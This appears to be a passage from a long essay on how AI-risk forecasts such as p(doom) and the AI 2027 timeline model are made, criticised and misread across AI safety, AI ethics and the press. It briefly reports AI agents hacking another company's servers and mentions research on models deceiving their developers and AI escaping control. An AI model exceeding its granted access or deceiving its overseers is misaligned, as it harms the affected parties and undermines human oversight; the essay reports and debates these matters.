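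To join the Alignment Forum, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Funders and researchers are often friends, colleagues or partners. According to Transformer, this closeness has led to less outside scrutiny, too much work on a few fashionable topics and less public trust. Language researchers complain, for example, that newcomers to interpretability "rediscover" existing methods because they ignore the conferences where others published them. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

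The argument is plausible, but Transformer doesn't show that forum research is wrong more often than academic research. Academics also follow fashions and marry each other, and some computer scientists now use ChatGPT for their peer reviews. Forum and academic research have also become less separate. *You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 post by a safety researcher, counts about a third of the best-paper awards at one leading machine learning conference as relevant to safety. The researcher guesses that conferences offer two to three times as much relevant work on current AI systems as the forums do.

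Krueger has urged safety researchers to publish in academic venues. When he asked why they didn't, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. A reply to his post *Publish or perish* gives better reasons not to publish there. It argues that preparing work for a conference could halve the useful research some people do, or push them toward less important questions, and that academics who care about AI risk will pass on the best ideas anyway. The last point assumes that those academics hear about the ideas and that someone notices which ones are mistaken.

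### What reviewers and forum readers catch

A peer reviewer has to read a paper whether or not it is popular, and may know about earlier work that the authors missed. Forum readers can point out an error within hours, in public, and the author can answer them. But they choose what to read, and many share the author's assumptions. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who are setting up a journal for alignment research, compare the options in *An alignment journal*, a post on its planned features:

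| Venue | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Cover many disciplines | Slow and conservative; often unfamiliar with alignment research |
| Machine learning conferences | Faster; some strong safety work | Rushed reviewers; too much emphasis on short-term capabilities |
| Workshops | Sometimes attract good alignment work | Weak quality control; papers count for little in an academic career |
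| Forums and preprints | Very fast; a few papers get deep scrutiny | Most work gets no expert review |

Even a prominent post may lack expert review. In an October 2025 post, Toby Ord drew a chain of numerical conclusions about the limits of a training method, partly by reading slopes off charts with redacted figures. The Effective Altruism Forum gave the post more attention in February 2026. Two months later, The Unjournal (2026), which pays experts to evaluate research, was still asking its team whether to commission an evaluation.

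Peer review has its own gap, which matters more for p(doom). *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers and found almost nothing about catastrophic risks. Of these papers, 97.1% had appeared at machine learning and language-processing venues, about 94% relied on automated metrics, and only about 1% studied people. Ahmed's complaint about narrow expertise therefore also applies to the reviewed part of the field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) looked at research on alignment safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and found that none of the work it cited had gone through formal peer review. Claims about the likelihood of catastrophe are often reviewed only on forums.

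This is partly because the two kinds of review accept different evidence. A 2026 post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, compares science to a court, which excludes rumors even when they would rightly shift a juror's credence. A Bayesian on a forum can give a speculative argument some weight. Scientists try to establish facts that people will accept whatever credence they started with, which takes longer. Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. The post warns that such caution could be fatal with AI, but it also expresses sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, vaccine bans would be more likely to follow than thoughtful AI laws.

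Neither kind of review ensures that anyone repeats the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the result fits a culture that rewards people more for admitting uncertainty than for checking each other's results. Navaie proposes replacing custom with eight written principles, including independent verification.

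MacKinlay and Riedel want to combine the strengths of both systems. They expect to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. According to *The Alignment Journal*, the editors began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. A reader of the launch announcement, also titled *An alignment journal*, thought that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" would make other academics feel the journal wasn't meant for them. The editors replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language. Another reader asked whether the journal would publish replications of experiments, and the editors said they had no plans to yet.

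## Criticism of the style from inside AI safety

Some of the sharpest critics of these habits belong to the community that practices them. They write on the same forums, and most of them bet, forecast or build models themselves. Their targets range from the phrase "p(doom)" to Bayesian reasoning as a whole.

### p(doom) as a summary

One critic, who uses prediction markets nearly every day, argued on LessWrong that p(doom) sounds precise but is vague, because people mean different things by doom. A listener who hears "40%" may think they have understood, and not realize they need to ask for details as they would after hearing "I'm worried about AI." The critic had met people who thought AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but gave a p(doom) of about 0%, because they expected it to keep a few thousand people alive.

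The number also doesn't show what a person has learned. The critic imagines a pessimist who starts at odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct, only because of a gloomy temperament. The pessimist then reads about a promising safety technique and moves to 9 to 1. That is a p(doom) of 90%, which sounds like a warning, but the pessimist's only evidence favors survival by 11 to 1. Anyone who averages this 90% with other people's numbers will be counting the pessimist's temperament rather than the evidence.

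A single probability can also hide the choices that people still have. Some people told the critic that their p(doom) was low because superintelligence would obviously be dangerous, so humanity would slow down before building it. Suppose one of them gives doom a 2% chance if countries slow down and 60% if they don't, and is 95% sure that they will. Their p(doom) is 4.9%, almost the same as that of someone who thinks the risk is 5% either way and sees no point in slowing down.

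Several commenters thought the critic went too far in calling p(doom) fatalistic. The captain of a high-school football team that has to play professionals can try hard to win and still expect to lose. One commenter guessed that their own best and worst choices would change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. This is a good answer to the critic for most individuals, but not for heads of government or AI companies, because when they predict that their rivals won't slow down, they give those rivals a reason to keep going.

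A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to using the phrase to persuade the public. People have to accept two strange ideas at once, that AI might kill everyone and that a one-off event can have a probability, and they can reject both by calling the number made up. Campaigners against climate change and nuclear war won support without converting anyone to Bayesian probability. The writer would rather get people used to probabilities through harmless statements, such as a 60% chance of going to a party. The writer describes the post as speculation informed by arguments on Twitter, so it is weak evidence about what persuades most people.

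Liron Shapira asks guests for their p(doom) on his podcast, Doom Debates, and defends the question. He agrees that arguing over whether the figure is 30% or 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests either give a figure far outside the 10% to 90% range or dispute what a probability is. When Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Shapira found their disagreement much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. He concedes that the answer may contain only about one bit of useful information but considers that bit important.

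This is a good reason to begin a conversation with the question, but not to stop there. It doesn't establish Shapira's view that people's policies follow from their probabilities, because someone who dislikes regulation may also be readier to think the danger is small. Another commenter pointed out that words have problems too. Some safety researchers seem cheerful and call the risk "high", as a climate scientist might, and listeners can't tell that they expect to die until someone asks for a number.

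### Partial truth and Bayesian credences

Richard Ngo's criticism starts with the theory behind the probabilities. Ngo's earlier *Against strong bayesianism* argues that an ideal Bayesian reasoner is a poor guide to how people or AI systems think. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) disputes the assumption that the claims people assign credences to are either true or false.

Ngo gives the example of the claim that the Earth is a sphere, which is mostly true. It is exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its center. Together, these claims imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its center, which would mean that there are no mountains. He would avoid this absurdity by judging whole models instead of separate statements. A spherical model of the Earth is closer to the truth than a flat one, and it works well for astronomy but is useless for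 finding somewhere to ski. Newton's mechanics is also closer to the truth than Aristotle's, but a Bayesian who asks only whether each theory is exactly true must give both a credence of about zero.

Ngo accepts that Bayesian reasoning works when people have already listed the hypotheses and exactly one of them is true, as in most bets. To find out whether a stranger's name is Mark, you can collect bits of evidence that each rule out half of the possibilities. But if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed even one usable bit toward uniting quantum theory with gravity, physicists would have finished long ago. Most of their work goes into inventing models, and Bayes' rule is little help with that. Ngo concludes that nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, because nobody has a sophisticated model of it. He also wants people to distinguish between credences based on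 rigorous models and those based on speculation.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied in the comments that partial truth doesn't solve these problems. If someone tells you a grocery store is 500 meters away, you want to know how large their error might be, in meters rather than degrees of truth. When the meaning of a word is unclear, a Bayesian can treat the speaker's meaning as another unknown. Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The friend may never have considered whether "extinct" covers people who have uploaded their minds to computers, or descendants who have become another species. In that case, Ngo thinks, there is no right answer to be uncertain about. Wentworth replied that a Bayesian model can contain unknowns that no fact about the physical world would settle.

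Ngo later objected that vagueness doesn't obey the laws of probability. If you give "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of 80% because "sphere" is vague, you also have to give at least 80% to the implied claim that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its center, which is false because there are mountains. A Bayesian can avoid this problem by giving "sphere" one fixed meaning. If it means a perfect sphere, the credence should be about zero. If it means something roughly round, the claim about equal distances no longer follows.

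But to answer this way, the Bayesian must first decide which meaning suits the purpose, and Wentworth agrees that Bayesianism has little to offer on such questions. He also agrees that people should think in large models instead of isolated statements. He and Ngo disagree mainly about whether a theory of reasoning that leaves out model-building is incomplete or misleading. Ngo has no finished alternative. He admits that degrees of truth have no widely accepted definition, so nobody could use them to score a forecaster.

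### A formula that reaches infinity

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal complains that a detailed model can consist largely of guesses. The critique examines the simulations published with the *AI 2027* scenario, which estimate when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

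The simpler simulation extrapolates AI's time horizon. A time horizon of one hour means that AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people an hour. The horizon starts at H₀ = 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes T₀ = 4.5 months. In the "superexponential" case, to which the forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40%, each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before. They set α at 10%, which makes the horizon after t months

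H(t) = H₀ / (1 − αt/T₀)^6.6

The horizon is about 24 hours after 22.5 months and about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, after 36 months. It becomes infinite at T₀/α = 45 months.

The starting horizon has no effect on that last date. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. Under the formula, with α at 10%, AI reaches that horizon in 37 months if it starts at 15 minutes and in 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it would need about six years from 15 minutes and almost 20 from 15 nanoseconds. The forecast therefore depends heavily on α, but the original simulation included no uncertainty about it, and titotal found no good explanation for the 10%.

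Past data couldn't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 measurements. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. He then drew six curves, each defensible with plausible arguments, that put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from 2026 to never.

He also found guesses where readers would expect calculations. In the write-up of the more complex simulation, the forecasters fitted a curve to AI's scores on a test of research engineering, but the code instead used dates they had chosen themselves. When titotal ran the simpler simulation backward, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

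Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and said his six curves would have suited their own blog. The 66% came from a bug, and fixing it delayed the median arrival date by nine months. Together, the corrections from titotal, another critic and the team itself moved Lifland's median in the simpler simulation from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

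But the forecasters defended the shape of the curve. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and AI can reach that in a finite time only if the doublings keep getting shorter. They also thought the nanosecond test was misleading, because the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker system should start with a much longer one. By the same formula, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling.

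This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the 10%. If AI will eventually have an infinite horizon, the doublings must get shorter at some point, though not necessarily now or by a fixed fraction. Lifland concedes that the formula is too aggressive for short tasks. His intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at tasks that take people weeks or months, but he kept the formula because he found no better one that was as simple. METR's measured doubling time has since fallen to about four months, which fits his view but also fits a faster, steady trend.

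Other forecasters objected to titotal's standards. Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks him for the substance of his critique but says he sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praises his technical investigation but calls his philosophical conclusions overconfident.

titotal's main practical conclusion is that people shouldn't base life decisions on such models and should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. If they ignore AGI because it is speculative, they are in effect assuming that it is far away. If they avoid every costly commitment, they are in effect assuming that it may be close. Someone who guesses that there is a 10% chance of AGI before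 they graduate can at least weigh that against the benefits, and may decide to go.

The example shows that a student needs a rough probability, but not that they need a simulation. The advantage of a simulation is that other people can check it. Titotal could check this one because the forecasters had published their code. But readers may trust a simulation before anyone has checked it. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and titotal's critique appeared in June, two months after the launch.

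### When the probability becomes the goal

The Violet Hour raises a concern about the constant use of explicit probabilities, drawing on the philosopher Thi Nguyen's idea of gamification. Someone might join a gym to become healthier, start measuring their body fat, and keep trying to reduce it after this has stopped doing them any good. In the same way, effective altruists who want to understand the future may end up debating the probabilities of the possibilities they have already listed, and stop looking for ones they have missed. For example, some reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI objected to how he had framed the premises, which they couldn't express by giving a premise 30% instead of 40%.

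The economist Tyler Cowen cited the collapse of FTX as evidence of such a blind spot. Hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund, so he doubted that they could predict threats to humanity. Scott Alexander responded with a parody in which a climatologist is wounded in a mass shooting, and critics ask why anyone should trust his climate forecasts when he couldn't foresee the shooting. The Violet Hour thinks the parody misses Cowen's point, because a climatologist has detailed models of one subject, whereas effective altruists claim to judge which of many very different risks matter most.

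The distinction is fair, but we can learn little from the collapse about the value of explicit probabilities. Professional investors who used other methods also failed to see it coming, and there is no evidence that the fund's staff would have done better with words instead of numbers. The essay also quotes a defense from another effective altruist, Arden, who points out that people have to set priorities anyway and that writing down a probability puts "rational pressure" on their thinking. The Violet Hour accepts this as long as people have already identified the considerations that matter.

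In 2023, Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, said he was uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, though he still considered the risk important. He distrusted long chains of reasoning about imprecise concepts, and he suspected that the community was better at finding and spreading arguments for doom than arguments against it. If a hundred people look for ways AI could kill everyone and five look for reasons it won't, the hundred will probably produce more arguments whichever side is right.

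Sempere's point is a reason not to judge by the number of arguments, but it doesn't show how far to lower an estimate, and an argument can be right even if its author went looking for it. Enthusiasm for the subject can't explain all of the concern, since even the AI Impacts respondents who had given it little thought had a median estimate of 5%. The point is a stronger objection to an estimate of 80% than to one of 5%.

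Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than Sempere, but he too has resisted requests for numbers. In a 2021 essay criticizing Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, he wrote that naming particular years harms thinking. He avoided translating his intuitions into probabilities for fear that the stated probabilities would be stupider than the intuitions. He also objected that Cotra's method depended on knowing how much computing power would produce a given result.

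Even a Bayesian as committed as Yudkowsky can doubt that he reads his own credences accurately. But nobody else can check an intuition he won't state. He admitted in the same essay that his behavior implied a median well before 2050. When he later gave a figure for the Mathematical Olympiad, other people could compare his judgment with Christiano's.

The Violet Hour quotes Nate Soares, who gives a different reason not to reduce everything to one number. Suppose some of your observations favor Mars being in the east by 15 bits, and others favor the west by 14. Subtracting leaves one bit in favor of the east, or odds of 2 to 1. Soares thinks you should instead wonder whether Mars moves, or whether you have moved without noticing. Similarly, someone who finds the arguments for both doom and safety overwhelming could report 50%, but they would do better to find out why their picture of AI supports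 both.

### Better numbers, fewer numbers or another theory

Several of these critics want better numbers. The LessWrong critic of p(doom) is happy to exchange probabilities once both people agree on the event and the conditions, but prefers to ask what evidence has changed someone's mind. Sempere wants forecasters to give more weight to weaknesses in the arguments and in the community that produces them. Lifland and his colleagues responded to titotal by building a new model.

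Others want fewer numbers. The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum would drop p(doom) from public debate but keep more specific probabilities for people who are used to them. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast because he thought a precise date would only make people overconfident. Yudkowsky prefers not to put numbers on his intuitions about timing. The Violet Hour wants more explicit probabilities in society at large but fewer among effective altruists, and would like them to spend more time explaining how they think AI will develop and studying whether the skills that make forecasters accurate over one year still work over several decades.

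Ngo wants another theory of reasoning, one that explains how people build models and how a model can be partly true. He would keep Bayesian credences for bets and prediction markets, where people have already agreed on the possible outcomes.

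## How AI ethics and AI safety researchers misread each other's numbers

People who bet on a forecast agree beforehand on what the number refers to, but the public had no such agreement with AI researchers when it saw one of their estimates in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His thread had 169 million views within five days, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Evan Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% mentioned earlier in a reply to Coxon.

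### Hubinger's post and the headlines

The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Hubinger's reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. GDN Online reported that he also called the risk from existing models "low" and didn't explain how AI would kill everyone.

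Hubinger said that a group of people think extinction is possible, but he gave the figure ">10%" only as his own estimate. It is also only a minimum, so someone who thinks the risk is 11% and someone who thinks it is 80% could both truthfully give it.

The headlines left out much of this. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned the minimum into a flat 10%, and a summary of the article added the condition "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger's estimate had carried that condition, his overall estimate would have been lower, because people might build the safeguards. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* makes the probability sound like a property of AI, like an atom's chance of decaying. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combines the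 number with the word "could" from a different sentence. A reader might think Hubinger had given a 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will do so.

Other writers described the odds as something researchers had calculated. Axios wrote in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction, and Winnerman wrote in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (2026) that they "have already calculated the odds". Axios reported in a separate explainer that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance, as though they were admitting a known fact, but it also explained that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

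In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) changed the deadline to 2030, perhaps because she confused Hubinger's decade with Coxon's. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would be a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

### Objections to publishing the number

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) accepts that credences are useful for comparing and updating beliefs. But he objects that most people, including journalists, who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks no such evidence exists. He also points out that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019. He thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong and leave out the percentage.

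Gold understands what Hubinger meant, but blames him for how other people would predictably take it. That is a fair criticism of a post on X by a senior employee, but less fair of the same sentence on a forum for people who use credences every day. Leaving out the number also has a drawback, because readers then supply their own, and the studies of verbal probabilities described earlier show how widely those vary. Omitting it might not have prevented the panic either, since the post in which Coxon resigned contained no probability.

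Gold's point about expertise also doesn't apply to everything Hubinger wrote. When he wrote that Anthropic didn't have a plan for aligning superintelligence, he was reporting something that the team he leads would be expected to know, and Anthropic could have refuted him by publishing a plan.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that only the speaker's reputation supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10–20%, but he also told CNN that people who give such estimates are reporting "their gut feeling". Shendruk goes too far when she writes that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, because AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI progress, though not its dangers. She also notes that religious predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong, but nobody would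 have survived to record a correct one.

The engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, worries about how experts' alarm affects the people who trust them. In his first year at university, he and some friends ran into a computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students panicked and switched off their computers, losing work just before their final exams. When the friends admitted it was a prank, some of the students didn't believe them. Cantrill concludes that the public has to trust experts about technology, so experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm. He fears that people will start to treat the number of frightened experts as evidence, even though many of those experts caught the fear from one another.

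That last worry is justified, for the reasons given earlier about double-counting shared evidence. But Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Hubinger apparently believes what he wrote. An expert who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction would also be abusing the public's trust by keeping quiet.

Cantrill also argues, from his experience of building computers, that intelligence alone doesn't let a machine act in the physical world, and that AI has only the access people give it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and according to Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI sometimes took weeks to find out about such hacks. These events weaken Cantrill's second claim, though breaking into servers is still very far from killing everyone.

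In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what the forecast is for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention, to build a reputation and sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast can fail to improve decisions. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They hadn't considered whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so the forecast couldn't help them decide what to build.

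A government would prepare differently for an engineered virus than for an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, but Hubinger didn't say which he expected when he gave his estimate of "more than 10%". Harford doubts that a ritual exchange of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start the conversation about prevention.

### What Hubinger was doing when he wrote it

Readers of Hubinger's post had to decide which speech act, in Austin's sense, he was performing. He wrote "I personally think", which suggests that he was reporting a belief. The belief also seems sincere, because in 2019, before Anthropic existed, he was the lead author of a paper on how a trained model might come to deceive its developers. Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, when no AI company had anything to gain from it.

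There is much less reason to think he was announcing a finding. He gave no data or method, and in its August risk report, which describes internal tests, Anthropic rated the risks of its current models in words, mostly as low or unlikely. A reader might still reasonably assume that the head of alignment science had based his figure on such tests.

Readers who took the 10% figure as an expert consensus had more evidence for their reading. Hubinger wrote "we", and his colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented the statements as experts supporting one another. These people agreed that the danger was real, but not necessarily on 10%. Senior staff might be more worried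 because they know more, or because worried people founded the company and promoted others like themselves. Lambert, who also works on AI models, considers complete extinction so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that other AI researchers backed the warning but the Pentagon rejected it.

People suspect a sales pitch because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that Axios thought could reach $2 trillion, and a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. But a company courting investors would be unlikely to choose to tell them that it has no plan for controlling its future products. Coxon also gave up stock options when he resigned.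 Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, sees the suspicion mainly as a sign of how little people trust the industry.

Sincerity doesn't fully remove the suspicion, because a company can profit from what its employees honestly believe, and may hire them because they believe it. Lambert accepts that Coxon and many others are sincere, but says staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts.

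Some people heard a plea for attention. Lambert reports that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and that Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. He suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to share the news, but doesn't think anyone expected it to spread so widely. Anyone who gives a warning wants people to notice it, so seeking publicity is weak evidence about whether the warning is right. The charge also applies more to Coxon than to Hubinger, who was replying to an existing post.

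Newport heard a threat. Threats normally come with a demand, and Hubinger made none, but his job understandably changed how people heard the sentence. An outside scientist who says that a product may kill everyone is making a forecast, but an employee of the manufacturer who says so is also making an admission. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison explains the anger well, but it also encourages the mistake about measurement, because an aircraft maker would have failure rates to support its figure.

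### How critics misread safety researchers

In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in *Scientific American* that AI companies justify talk of existential risk with "pseudoscientific research reports". The charge fits a report that presents guesses as calculations, but not a person who writes "I personally think", because that person is stating a degree of belief rather than claiming to have measured the risk. According to KQED, Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* divides people into "boosters", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect collapse or extinction. Lambert doesn't clearly fit either group, because he dismisses extinction but takes the risk of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously.

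Critics also often assume that people who worry about extinction don't care about the harm AI is doing now. Shendruk calls extinction a distraction and points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents. In one of them, scammers used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Hubinger's post on X didn't mention such cases, but it was only a few sentences long, too short to show what else Hubinger cares about.

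In a 2025 paper, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, some participants read headlines about AI catastrophes. The headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both concerns at once. They don't show that legislators, who have limited time, can attend to both, or that funders will pay for both.

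Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, considers claims of existential risk overblown and thinks that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She says company leaders market unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws.

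This may be right about the companies' lobbying but wrong about Hubinger. Safety researchers' warnings also encourage laws that no AI company would ask for. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, planned to brief other senators on AI's dangers a week after the posts.

### How safety researchers misread critics

In 2023 Scott Alexander coined the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that nobody can predict what AI will do, so everything will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody could foresee AI's consequences and that people should go ahead with it anyway. The argument Alexander described is bad, but Cowen hadn't said that everything would be fine. He had called extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and had also argued that China would build AI if America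 didn't.

A safety researcher who hears "there is no evidence for 10%" as "the probability is zero" makes the same mistake. Gold says the number has no evidence behind it and that AI of course poses serious risks. Other critics do think the probability is close to zero, at least for the systems companies are building now. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. A researcher can only find out which view a critic holds by asking.

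Safety researchers can also mistake an objection about power for ignorance of probability. Critics who already know what Hubinger's 10% means are asking why a figure like this should influence policy. Harford has spent years explaining statistics to the public and still objects. A translation wouldn't have satisfied him, though Axios suggests that one would solve the problem when it writes that AI researchers speak "a probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people.

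Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects that danger to some people counts for less than danger to others. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists people whose lives AI already threatens or harms, including low-wage workers, Black people and disabled people. She argues that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter yet. Goedecke, who has followed the safety community for years without fully joining it, says he hates the argument that people should ignore AI risk because something else is more urgent, and replies that people can worry about several risks at once. That is true, but it doesn't answer Whittaker's question of why danger to some people becomes an emergency only when others share it.

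Hinton had given his critics some reason to be suspicious. When CNN asked him in 2023 about the concerns that Gebru and others had raised at Google, he answered that they weren't as existentially serious as the idea of machines taking over. He was comparing how bad the harms would be, and extinction would be worse, but people who were already being harmed could reasonably take him to mean that they would have to wait.

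In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies that they connect with the eugenics movement. A safety researcher can fairly reply that the origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true, but that reply doesn't address the paper's engineering argument. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do in every situation. They want developers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence supports their case, and the two sides can discuss it without using probabilities.

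### Disagreements that would remain

If Hubinger and Gebru could each pass the other's ideological Turing test, they would no longer argue about whether the 10% was a measurement or an advertisement. They would probably still disagree about whether companies are close to building anything that could kill everyone, which is a factual question that understanding each other better won't settle.

They could also agree on the number and disagree about what follows from it. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all take the risk of extinction seriously, yet Coxon resigned, Hubinger stayed, and Amodei published a plan to keep building. Two people who both put the risk at 11% might make opposite choices because one thinks the risk would be 12% without their work at the company and the other thinks it would be 10%. The essay *Varieties of doom* rejects the idea that a p(doom) above 10% settles what a person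 should do, a view its author has encountered among people worried about AI.

Another disagreement is about who should decide. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies have so much power over the future, regardless of whether AI will cause extinction. Someone who objects to that power would still object if Hubinger lowered his estimate to 1%. A safety researcher might reply that a careful company is better than a careless one, but that is an argument about politics and competition, which a scoring rule can't settle.

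### Attempts to bring the communities together

In 2025, Harding and Kirk-Giannini proposed treating AI safety and AI ethics as one field. Late that year, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how far apart the two communities were. In 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two, so losing a few people could cut off much of the contact. These figures provide a baseline for judging later efforts, but they can't show whether any of those efforts worked.

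In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues from *AI 2027*. It lists points the two groups agree on, such as that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments need more ability to track what companies are doing. It doesn't try to reconcile their very different forecasts. The essay is good evidence that people can agree on precautions without agreeing on a probability, but it doesn't show that working together changed anyone's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor also already accept that one-off events can have probabilities, which made them easier partners for forecasters than Gebru or Bender would have been. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's 2026 proposal, described earlier, takes a similar approach.

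Some of Hubinger's angriest critics also want measures close to those safety researchers want. Newport thinks these companies can't build superintelligence, but he wants them to stop giving ever more power to agents that have hacking tools and run for days without supervision. He also welcomed Gary Marcus's call for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% could support both measures.

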